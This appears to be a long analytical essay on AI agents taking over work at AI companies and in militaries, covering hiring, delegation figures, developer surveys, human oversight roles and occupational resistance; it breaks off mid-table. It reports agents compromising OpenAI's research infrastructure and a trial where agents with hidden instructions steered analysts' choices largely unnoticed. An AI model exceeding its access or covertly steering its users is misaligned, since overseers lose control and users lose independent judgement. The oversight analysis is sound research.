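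### The people Anthropic didn't hire

Junior staff made up 27 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company tripled in size in a year and that technical hiring still grew. Because the junior share of new hires fell to a third of its earlier level, the number of juniors hired fell only if technical hiring less than tripled.

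AI probably explains part of the change. In April 2026 about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, though most did not. Anthropic was also becoming richer and better known, which may have made it easier to attract experienced people.

Whatever their cause, the hiring figures suggest one reason why agents could spread so quickly through Anthropic. Some of the people with most to lose are applicants who were never hired, so they could not object from inside the organization as the Air Force pilots who lost their place in the cockpit could. According to Mint, the study acknowledges that protecting current employees does nothing for these applicants.

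Current employees have had some protection. The company says it identifies jobs at risk and moves the people in them to other work. For example, Inc. Russia reports that a product design team that used to write short texts for the website handed that task to AI in spring 2026 and began writing prompts and tests for the model instead. Reassigning people in this way should reduce occupational resistance, because they keep their jobs.

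Anthropic's hiring managers also increasingly favour people who are comfortable with agents. In 2024 about 5 percent of their assessments of technical candidates mentioned a record of using AI tools, and by 2026 that share had tripled. Some companies use performance reviews to push existing staff towards AI, but a company growing this fast can change its culture through hiring. Because Anthropic selects for people who are comfortable with agents, its staff's willingness to delegate is poor evidence of how software developers elsewhere would behave.

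### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

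OpenAI and Anthropic measure delegation differently, so their figures don't establish that Anthropic's researchers delegate six times as much as OpenAI's. OpenAI divides agents' time by the work of its whole research organisation, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure, and its figures miss some agent use. Anthropic's ratio covers employees and the agents they direct. The companies may also count subagents differently. By each company's own count, agents' hours overtook people's during the first eight months of 2026.

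People still had to help with the longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks successfully and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which might well include those that most needed a person's judgement.

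According to OpenAI, people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. As evidence, it reports that when it classified the text its coding agents produced by type of research work, very little was high-level planning. But planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents did all of it, because a decision to abandon a project takes a sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

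One team at OpenAI gave up a task without apparent resistance. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and this team stopped its sessions to work on improving its systems. Few people build a professional identity around answering the same questions every week, and nobody seems to have lost a job over the change.

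In September Anthropic published a measure of who is in charge of its research tasks, which counts of hours do not capture. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that to lead a task, the AI must be able to complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Supervision could mean required approval (level 3) or only a veto (level 4). Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

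The company also said that it screens every action its agents take before they carry it out. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Each of its roughly 3,500 employees would have had to screen almost 300,000 actions that month to do this by hand, so software must be doing nearly all the screening, though a person may still approve the finished work.

### How other developers divide the work

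Surveys of software developers outside AI companies help show whether AI companies are unusual. In August and September 2026, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 developers, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly. It asked who should do each of 19 tasks. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each answer, with "mainly" answers counted under "person" or "agent".

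| Task | Users: person | Users: both equally | Users: agent | Non-users: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 | 96 |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83 | 9 | 8 | 95 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46 | 26 | 28 | 78 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36 | 28 | 36 | 51 |
| Splitting work into parts a person can review | 27 | 30 | 43 | 55 |
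| Writing code and checking it with automatic tests | 15 | 19 | 66 | 59 |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4 | 12 | 84 | 41 |

Ververs and colleagues conclude that two of these tasks, splitting up the work and judging which information matters, used to belong to people and are now shared between people and agents. Their baseline is what four prominent programmers wrote on their blogs in 2025. These four were ahead of most developers at the time, so the change among ordinary developers may have been larger. But "shared" is an average of users' differing views, and more users would give the splitting of work mainly to an agent than would divide it equally.

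Users and non-users of agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The two groups differed by 44 percentage points on letting agents write code, but by only 10 on letting them make the final decision to ship. This suggests that developers don't keep that decision merely because they are unfamiliar with agents. If they did, users should be much more willing than non-users to give it up. The comparison is imperfect because people who already liked agents were more likely to become users. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63 percent of respondents who named a country worked in Germany.

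The answers on reviewing are perhaps the most important in the table. Most users leave the final judgement to a person, but they are evenly split on who should look for the problems that judgement depends on. A developer can therefore let an agent look for problems, then make the final judgement by approving the change because the agent found none.

Developers in 2025 checked more of the work themselves. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All 11 observed developers whose tasks involved design kept control of it by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's draft. The survey respondents changed the agent's code about half the time. They also enjoyed working with agents, rating it 5.1 out of 6, but the researchers had deliberately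 recruited people interested in AI.

Of the 13 developers, nine were working within their own expertise, and they reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code. They mostly watched the agent's decisions and whether the program worked. Someone worried only about errors would check unfamiliar work more carefully. The pattern makes sense if checking is the most time-consuming part of the work, because unfamiliar code is slow to read. With so few people, it could also mean that the unfamiliar tasks mattered less.

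Usage records show that people have replaced approval with a veto in some of their work with agents. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40 percent. These experienced users also used their veto more, interrupting the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of the difference will be because people who disliked the tool stopped using it. A developer who lets an agent edit files freely may also still insist on approving the final change.

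### Why people still choose the research

At both AI companies, the available evidence suggests the following limits. The levels are rough, because neither company publishes who can stop what.

| Task | Level | What mostly keeps it there |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 3, with many single steps at 4 | The cost of checking |
| Running an experiment that a person has specified | 3 or 4 | The cost of checking |
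| Choosing what to research | 2 | Capability, and the time it takes for a bad choice to show |
| Scaling up, pausing or releasing a model | 1 or 2 | Company rules |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says people still choose the research because Claude is much worse than they are at choosing goals. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added. Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed each model the work up to that point, asked for the next step, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's answer was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 was judged better 64 percent of the time.

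Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was making a mistake. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. At those two success rates, a model would give the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers were going wrong in over two-thirds of all moments. Such a model could be very useful for advising someone who is stuck (level 2) and still be a bad choice to run the project.

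A second explanation is the difficulty of checking the work. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code, and a research direction is harder to check than code. An automated test can show within minutes that code fails, whereas a poor choice of research problem may look reasonable for months. One engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study said Claude was excellent wherever checking took little effort compared with doing the work. Choosing a research problem is nearly the opposite, because proposing one takes a moment and finding out whether it was worth pursuing takes a great deal of work.

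In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Their success depended on results being easy to check. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

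Professional identity has less support as an explanation, because some people were sad to hand over code but did so anyway. Anthropic's 2025 interviews do show some signs of it. One engineer said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it, and staff said that 44 percent of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed anyway. Describing whatever part of the job AI can't yet do as "taste" also flatters the people who do it. But an engineer who had programmed for 25 years and called that skill central to their professional satisfaction described the change as the end of an era, which suggests the loss had already happened.

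If people kept control of research direction because it is part of their identity, experts should guard it most closely. The closest evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by customers and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Knowing the work well seems to help people delegate it, probably because they can say exactly what they want. Experts are not refusing to delegate, but they could still be keeping the decisions they care about most, and the Microsoft survey found a small effect of that kind.

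Anthropic doubts that taste will remain unique to humans, and suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in predicting this, but the prediction is also inconvenient for its own researchers, who would have had reason to argue the opposite.

But the companies have made rules that leave people to decide whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These rules are better justified than most claims that a person must decide. For nearly any other task, evidence that a machine does it well is a good reason to hand it over. But a release review assesses whether the model can be trusted, and a model with bad judgement might make the same mistake in the review as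 in its work. Making the model more capable doesn't remove that problem, and a second model trained in the same way may share the fault.

OpenAI's rules also followed real failures, as one would expect if its caution was justified. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted a new model, Astra, to more secure systems because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. The company was taking back permissions it had already given to machines, and no occupation stood to gain from that.

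In the week after the August restriction, the computing power that OpenAI gave to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but experiments with other models used about 85 percent of what was freed. Researchers who lost access to one model could carry on with another, so it is hard to tell from this case whether they would accept a rule that stopped their work altogether.

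## The human roles that remain and how much they decide

Where armed forces and AI companies stop handing work to autonomous systems, the people who remain usually choose the goal, watch the system or approve what it produces. People hold a role if the rules give it to them, but they affect the result only if a different judgement on their part would have changed it. A person could hold a role for years without affecting any result.

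Counting how often someone steps in doesn't show how much they decide, as with the officers who approved Maven's targets. The surest way to find out is to change the machine's behaviour and watch what the person does.

### Six roles and what they require

| Role | The holder must know | The holder must see | The holder must be able to stop or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | What the organisation wants, and how the machine treats a loose instruction | The options the machine left out | The goal, even after work has begun |
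| Supervising | Which tasks the machine finds hard | What it is doing, early enough to act | Its current action, without causing a worse problem |
| Approving | How to tell a good proposal from a bad one | Some evidence that didn't come from the machine | The proposal, without being punished for the delay |
| Answering for the outcome | What the machine had permission to do | A record of who or what decided each step | The use of the machine for that task |
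| Dealing with other people | What those people need | What the machine will do that affects them | The machine's plans, so as to keep a promise |
| Training successors | How the work is done and how it goes wrong | What learners can do without help | Learners' use of the machine |

One remaining human role is setting aims. A pilot does this by giving an uncrewed jet broad orders, and people at OpenAI do it by choosing the company's research priorities. This role can shrink even if the rules stay the same. If an agent draws up the shortlist of experiments, the researcher who picks one has decided less than it seems. Another role is supervising, which a pilot does when watching an uncrewed jet manoeuvre and an engineer at Anthropic does with several agents running at once.

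Approving an attack is a legal duty as well as a procedural step. *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, discusses Fury, the aircraft that the US Air Force calls the YFQ-44A. Fury's designers want it to give pilots extra seconds to decide when and how to strike, and the article connects those seconds to the precautions that the law of war requires before an attack. But the pilot gains nothing if the aircraft finds more targets and the pilot uses the extra seconds to approve attacks on them.

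Anthropic found a similar problem with Claude Code. When a task needed dozens of actions, users sometimes stopped paying attention to the repeated permission requests. Anthropic added a mode that lets users review and edit a whole plan before the agent starts, and still interrupt it later. One plan is easier to read properly than 40 prompts, but it can't show what the agent will do if something unexpected happens, so this change makes supervision during the work more important.

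American commanders answer for attacks that software helped to plan, and engineers at AI companies answer for changes that an agent wrote. Another role is dealing with other people, as when a controller on the ground talks to an aircrew about a strike near friendly troops, or when Anthropic's executives negotiated with the Pentagon over what Claude may do. The controller and the executives would be of little use if they couldn't make a commitment and have the machine's operators keep it. Flight instructors also train new crews, and senior engineers train junior ones. Training successors is the easiest of the six roles to neglect because neglecting it causes no visible problems for years.

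### A trial in which a coin chose the advice

People who delegate to an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In October 2026 the company published a test of that assumption, a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin). Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour, all of them experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another.

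The analysts advised Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for farms that chose to join. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal.

To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two options that a competent statistician could defend. Before they started, coin flips decided which option each analyst's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side, never distort the data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The table lists the options as described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026),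 with rates of agreement from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare changes over time | 82% |
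| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if the agent had had no influence. A better measure of influence is the difference the agent's position made: analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, its position determined about 72 of every 100 choices. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's position by chance, which brings the total to 86.

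Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that when the agent argued against a side analysts had already taken, they switched 60 percent of the time. When it agreed with them, only 6 percent changed their minds. But the agent stated its side first in 77 percent of the decisions, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

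The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured the opposite. The main analysis put the difference at 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that a simpler analysis gave p = 0.037, and that both figures come from one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so there was less room for argument.

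But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. From the side assigned by coin flip for each choice, Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, an agent can steer a recommendation without arguing for it, by influencing how people calculate the estimate.

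The analysts mostly didn't report this influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people asked to justify a method naturally give reasons without saying where the reasons came from. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

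Experts also misjudge this sort of influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it, while the agents largely attributed their valuations to professional judgement.

### How far the result carries

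Anthropic's agents were told to take a side. An ordinary agent might push less, but it wouldn't be neutral. In a separate check, an agent with no such orders settled on the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The trial used one task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming, whereas an agronomist might have had firm views on yield per hectare. Nearly a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience of this kind of work. The researchers also registered their analysis plan late, after 17 people had started, although a 72-point effect doesn't depend on fine details of the analysis.

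Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With fifty participants, the study was too small to rule out that experience offers moderate protection.

Eleven other analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The eleven took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent. Because the eleven had less experience on average and chose for themselves not to use an agent, the trial doesn't show how much of the difference the agent caused.

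### Why reasonable advice still matters

It was reasonable for the analysts to agree with the agent, since both options were defensible on every choice. Somebody with an hour to spend and no knowledge of farming can sensibly accept a good argument from it, as they would from a colleague. The experiments on automation bias concern a different situation, in which people accept a wrong answer.

Oversight is difficult because organisations treat a signature as evidence that someone other than the agent has considered the question. A reviewer looking for mistakes won't notice that the agent chose the method, because the method isn't a mistake. But such choices can greatly affect the result. When Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an AI agent redo one of its earlier analyses, the choice of model moved the main estimate by up to 100 percent. Nesta's own analysts had found that the data violated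 core assumptions of the method, but none of the agent's runs detected this.

*AI Coding Agents in an Economics Team*, a practitioner's slide deck, lists what economists "never delegate", starting with the choice of method and the way to isolate a cause. The analysts in the trial hadn't formally delegated those choices either, but a coin flip determined most of them.

Shared leanings could also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose five teams each make a choice on which experts are evenly split. If the teams decide independently, all five will agree about 6 percent of the time, so agreement is informative. If they all use an agent with the same leaning and each follow it 86 percent of the time, all five will agree about 47 percent of the time, and a reader of their reports would have little idea why. Anthropic has raised the same worry about social science, where AI's analytical habits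 could affect what a whole field believes.

Agents may not be that uniform. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared them with teams of human analysts working on the same question. OpenAI's Codex varied its methods as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code varied them considerably more. The 91 percent in Anthropic's check may therefore reflect a task with only two main options at each step. The study also found that changing the prompt reversed one agent's final verdicts but left its estimates almost the same, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would have seen nothing odd.

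Herdagdelen and colleagues mention the case of an AI company studying whether its next model is safe. If staff let the current model decide how to measure danger, a person's approval of the study is a less independent check than the company assumes in its release rules. The researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Both seem worth trying, and repeating the trial with these changes could show whether either works.

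### From pilot to dog handler

Supervising an agent in flight is a different problem because the person has to judge its actions as they happen. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search 2026, War on the Rocks) describes test flights of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. Search writes that one keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler".

A pilot who sees an aircraft do something unexpected assumes it has malfunctioned. That is normally right, since a conventional autopilot follows written rules, and a conventional drone that loses its link carries out a fixed list of actions. The software in the new jets looks for its own way to carry out an order. It may surprise the operator because it has found a better way, or because it is about to hit another aircraft.

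The task on the first live flight with this software was very simple: hold an altitude and a speed while staying inside an area on the map. The software had to work out which way to turn, and it turned the wrong way. Search then ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. He had an expert on call and an agreed fallback, but a pilot in combat could not count on either.

Search's other example is a patrol area that loses one corner during a mission. A human pilot would barely notice. An agent might start cutting across the area to cover more ground, and the operator would have to decide whether that was clever or dangerous. He argues that nobody currently has a good way to record that decision and pass it on. Any fix would require changing Air Force-wide rules or one aircraft's manual.

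Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft, which Search has reviewed. He says no guidance yet teaches operators to distinguish an agent's unexpected but intelligent behavior from a fault. He wants a manual for supervising agents on any aircraft. It would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent, express the risk as a probability, account for how much attention the operator can spare, and define the operator's responsibilities. How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. An F-16 pilot with 20 years in close air support might struggle to learn the B-2 bomber's mission, while an agent might manage that change easily but fail because the patrol area was no longer a rectangle.

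This is a sound diagnosis, but the probabilities will be hard to get. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Simulators can supply that many if they are realistic enough, but a software update may mean repeating the tests. Besides the probability of a fault, operators need to know how much harm it could do and what they would lose by stopping the system. If 99 in 100 surprising manoeuvres are harmless and the other would cause a collision, stopping all of them makes sense when each stop loses only a few seconds of patrol, but much less sense when the system is dodging a missile.

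*Search* also recommends giving combat aircrew the final say on how to classify the tasks. Aircrew know what matters in a fight but have a stake in the result, so someone outside the group should check their classifications against test data. Training should probably mix agents that misbehave on purpose with agents that do something strange but useful, since an operator who practises only with faults will learn to stop everything.

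### What scientists want to check

Researchers who use agents have views on what a person must verify. In November 2026 Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models and tools for science, published interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists (*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*). Most of the work they wanted to hand over was slow or repetitive, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration.

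Several researchers check an agent's answers against the original publications instead of trusting a summary. They worry about confident statements that are subtly wrong, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 adds that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it used the method they asked for and which files it opened. Ai2 groups the concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

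Seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys can't represent scientists in general. They also described what they think people should check, which may be more than they check in practice. Still, their list goes well beyond accuracy. Their demand to see what the agent left out is particularly useful given Anthropic's trial, where the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Comparing its claims with the original sources would not have revealed this omission, because the claims were true.

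One early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

### Taking the blame

A person can have little control over a machine and still be held responsible for what it does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a highly automated system may take the blame for it, which protects the technology's reputation.

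One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to France, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without a speed reading, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

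The design of the aircraft made the mistake harder to correct. The two control sticks weren't linked, so neither pilot could feel that the other was doing the opposite. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, which made it seem as if the correct action had caused the problem. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

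French investigators blamed several causes, including the systems' feedback and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, and they count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under these rules, only the pilot can be at fault when pilot and autopilot interact badly.

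The case is less one-sided than the metaphor suggests. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, and that automation has made flying much safer. Operators also don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. It took months of inquiry to find the fault, which the technicians had no way to see. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly when an accident is sudden and public and they knew something was wrong.

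A pilot directing several uncrewed jets in combat would fit that description well, as would a developer who approved an agent's change an hour before a customer's system failed. Most developers already say they should answer for an agent's mistakes. That is honourable, but it makes it easy for an employer to give each developer more agents than anyone could watch. A fairer rule would hold whoever set the number of agents per person responsible for errors caused by overload.

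### Who will supervise in ten years?

Flight 447 also illustrates how people lose skills they seldom use. Two of its three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbuses, monitoring more than flying. Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over, and some accounts treat this decline as a main reason the crew couldn't recover. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that similarly warns that automating routine tasks in science could erode essential skills and weaken the training of new researchers.

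An experiment in Kenya, described by Kim in *AI can boost your business — or quietly make it worse*, suggests that supervisors need to be able to do the work themselves. Researchers gave half of a group of small-business owners a chatbot based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Among those who received it, sales and profits rose by more than 15 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by roughly 10 percent for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the stronger ones picked out the suggestions that suited their business, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic advice.

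Search's account partly contradicts this, because a pilot's sense of what is difficult can mislead when different things are difficult for the machine. In Anthropic's trial, experience didn't reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence. Experience probably helps people reject advice that is bad for their situation, but helps them less in noticing when good advice has closed off an alternative. Supervisors may need practice both in doing the work and in working with the machine, and few courses teach the latter.

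The supply of such people depends on decisions that employers are making now. Suppose an organisation needs 100 supervisors with ten years' experience, loses ten of them a year, and keeps half its recruits long enough to qualify. It has to hire 20 juniors a year to replace the supervisors who leave. If it hires only seven, the shortage won't appear for a decade, but after that only three or four people will qualify each year to fill ten vacancies.

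Those numbers are invented, but hiring at Anthropic has moved in that direction, with juniors making up a much smaller share of new technical staff than in early 2025. An AI company can hire experienced people from elsewhere as long as someone else trains them. Armed forces mostly can't, because they promote officers from within, and a squadron that wants a commander with 15 years' experience in 2041 has to recruit that person about now. This gives militaries a strong reason to keep junior posts, even ones that a machine could fill. AI companies may be betting that agents will need far fewer supervisors by then. They could be right, given how quickly the models improve, but if they are wrong, they will need people with ten years' experience and won't be able to train them quickly.

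Juniors could also learn from more practice. With an agent, a beginner can attempt more projects in a year than a senior engineer used to see in several, and simulators can do the same for pilots. But learning to judge the work depends on sometimes having to do it without help, so the biologist's self-imposed limit makes sense. Employers could easily test trainees' judgment by occasionally giving them a task with the agent switched off.

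### Telling a role from a signature

An outsider could learn a good deal about a remaining role by asking:

- If someone slipped a known error into the machine's work, how often would this person catch it?
- Did they form a view before they saw the machine's, and can they make the case for the option it didn't recommend?
- What evidence do they have that came from somewhere else?
- Can they stop the machine in time, and what happened to the last person who did?
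- Who decided how much work one person should oversee, and does that person share the blame when it proves too much?
- Who is learning to do this job, and how much of it can they do with the machine switched off?

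## Whether resistance will last, and whether it should

Some people expect occupations to keep humans in charge of machines for decades by refusing to let go. The argument runs as follows:

1. Occupations can block a handover, because they control training, certification and procurement.
2. They have reason to, because a handover costs their members standing, pay or promotion.
3. Rivals will not force them to give way.
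4. Human roles will therefore persist.

Each of the argument's three premises is true somewhere, but the argument holds only if all three are true in the same place and for a long time.

### Who can block a handover

Experienced pilots write the courses, examine the trainees and sit on the boards that decide what the next aircraft must do. They can therefore stop flying from being handed over to autonomous systems without disobeying anyone. If no course teaches crews to supervise an autonomous system, nobody qualifies to do so and the system goes unused. The Air Force's twelve-year wait for automatic landing suggests how long an occupation can delay automation this way.

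Software developers have nothing comparable. Nobody needs a licence to write software, and an employer can change everyone's tools in an afternoon. Developers can reject an agent's changes in review, but only as long as the company requires a review.

Leaders who can't persuade an occupation can bypass it. General White did so with his career field for missile officers, and Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024. A new unit has its own school, budget and promotions, so it doesn't depend on the school that the old occupation controls. But it needs a senior leader to protect it for years, and if it succeeds, its members become an occupation too. Today's drone pilots have as much to lose from software that flies drones as bomber pilots had from missiles.

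Turnover also weakens resistance, much faster in some organizations than in others. If an air force replaces 5 percent of its officers a year, about 60 percent of today's officers will still be there in ten years, and they will have chosen and trained many of the others. When a company triples in size within a year, as Anthropic did, at least two-thirds of its staff are newcomers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humanity could gradually lose influence, argues that employers and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take it over. An occupation can then shrink before the machine is ready, which leaves fewer people to object.

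### When the reason to resist goes away

An occupation's incentive to resist can change. Fighter pilots who will direct uncrewed jets stand to gain from them, and AI company staff who own shares stand to gain from autonomous systems. Experience can also change people's minds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, who found that American military operators were at first sceptical about AI but now develop and use Project Maven.

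Human roles can outlast resistance, because an occupation that gets a good settlement may stop resisting and still keep a role. If people are still directing uncrewed aircraft in 2040, that alone won't show that resistance kept them there.

### How rivals force the issue

In October 1943 the Americans sent 291 bombers to Schweinfurt, deep inside Germany, with no fighter escort for most of the way. The generals in charge had long believed that bombers could defend themselves. After losing 60 aircraft that day, they stopped such raids until they had fighters with enough range to escort the bombers.

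*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will inevitably decide to replace human operators with AI, since failing to adopt a better system may look irresponsible. "Inevitably" is too strong. Losses will persuade commanders to replace operators only if they think a machine would have done better, and a commander who has seen a Patriot battery shoot down a friendly aircraft may want to keep them. Many armed forces also go decades without a major war. Nobody can be sure which military is ahead in those years, so an occupation can keep its role.

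AI companies get no such quiet periods, because customers can move to a rival at any time. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure throughout society, and predict that those who resist reducing human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. But recent progress gives little reason to doubt this assumption, and today's systems would create considerable pressure even if progress stopped.

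Rivals can't force anyone's hand if the same rule binds them all. Airlines show how well that can protect an occupation.

### One pilot or two

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit might hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Only the captain and co-pilot remain. The main American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), argued on safety grounds for keeping a third crew member on new jets until 1981, when a presidential task force from outside the occupation found that safety didn't require one. The union accepted the result.

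They are now defending the second pilot. Airbus and Dassault want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported that European regulators were considering limited flights of this kind as early as 2027. An airline could then send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four.

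The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, managed a research project on whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the project's interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

| What a second pilot does | What the researchers found about flying without one |
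|---|---|
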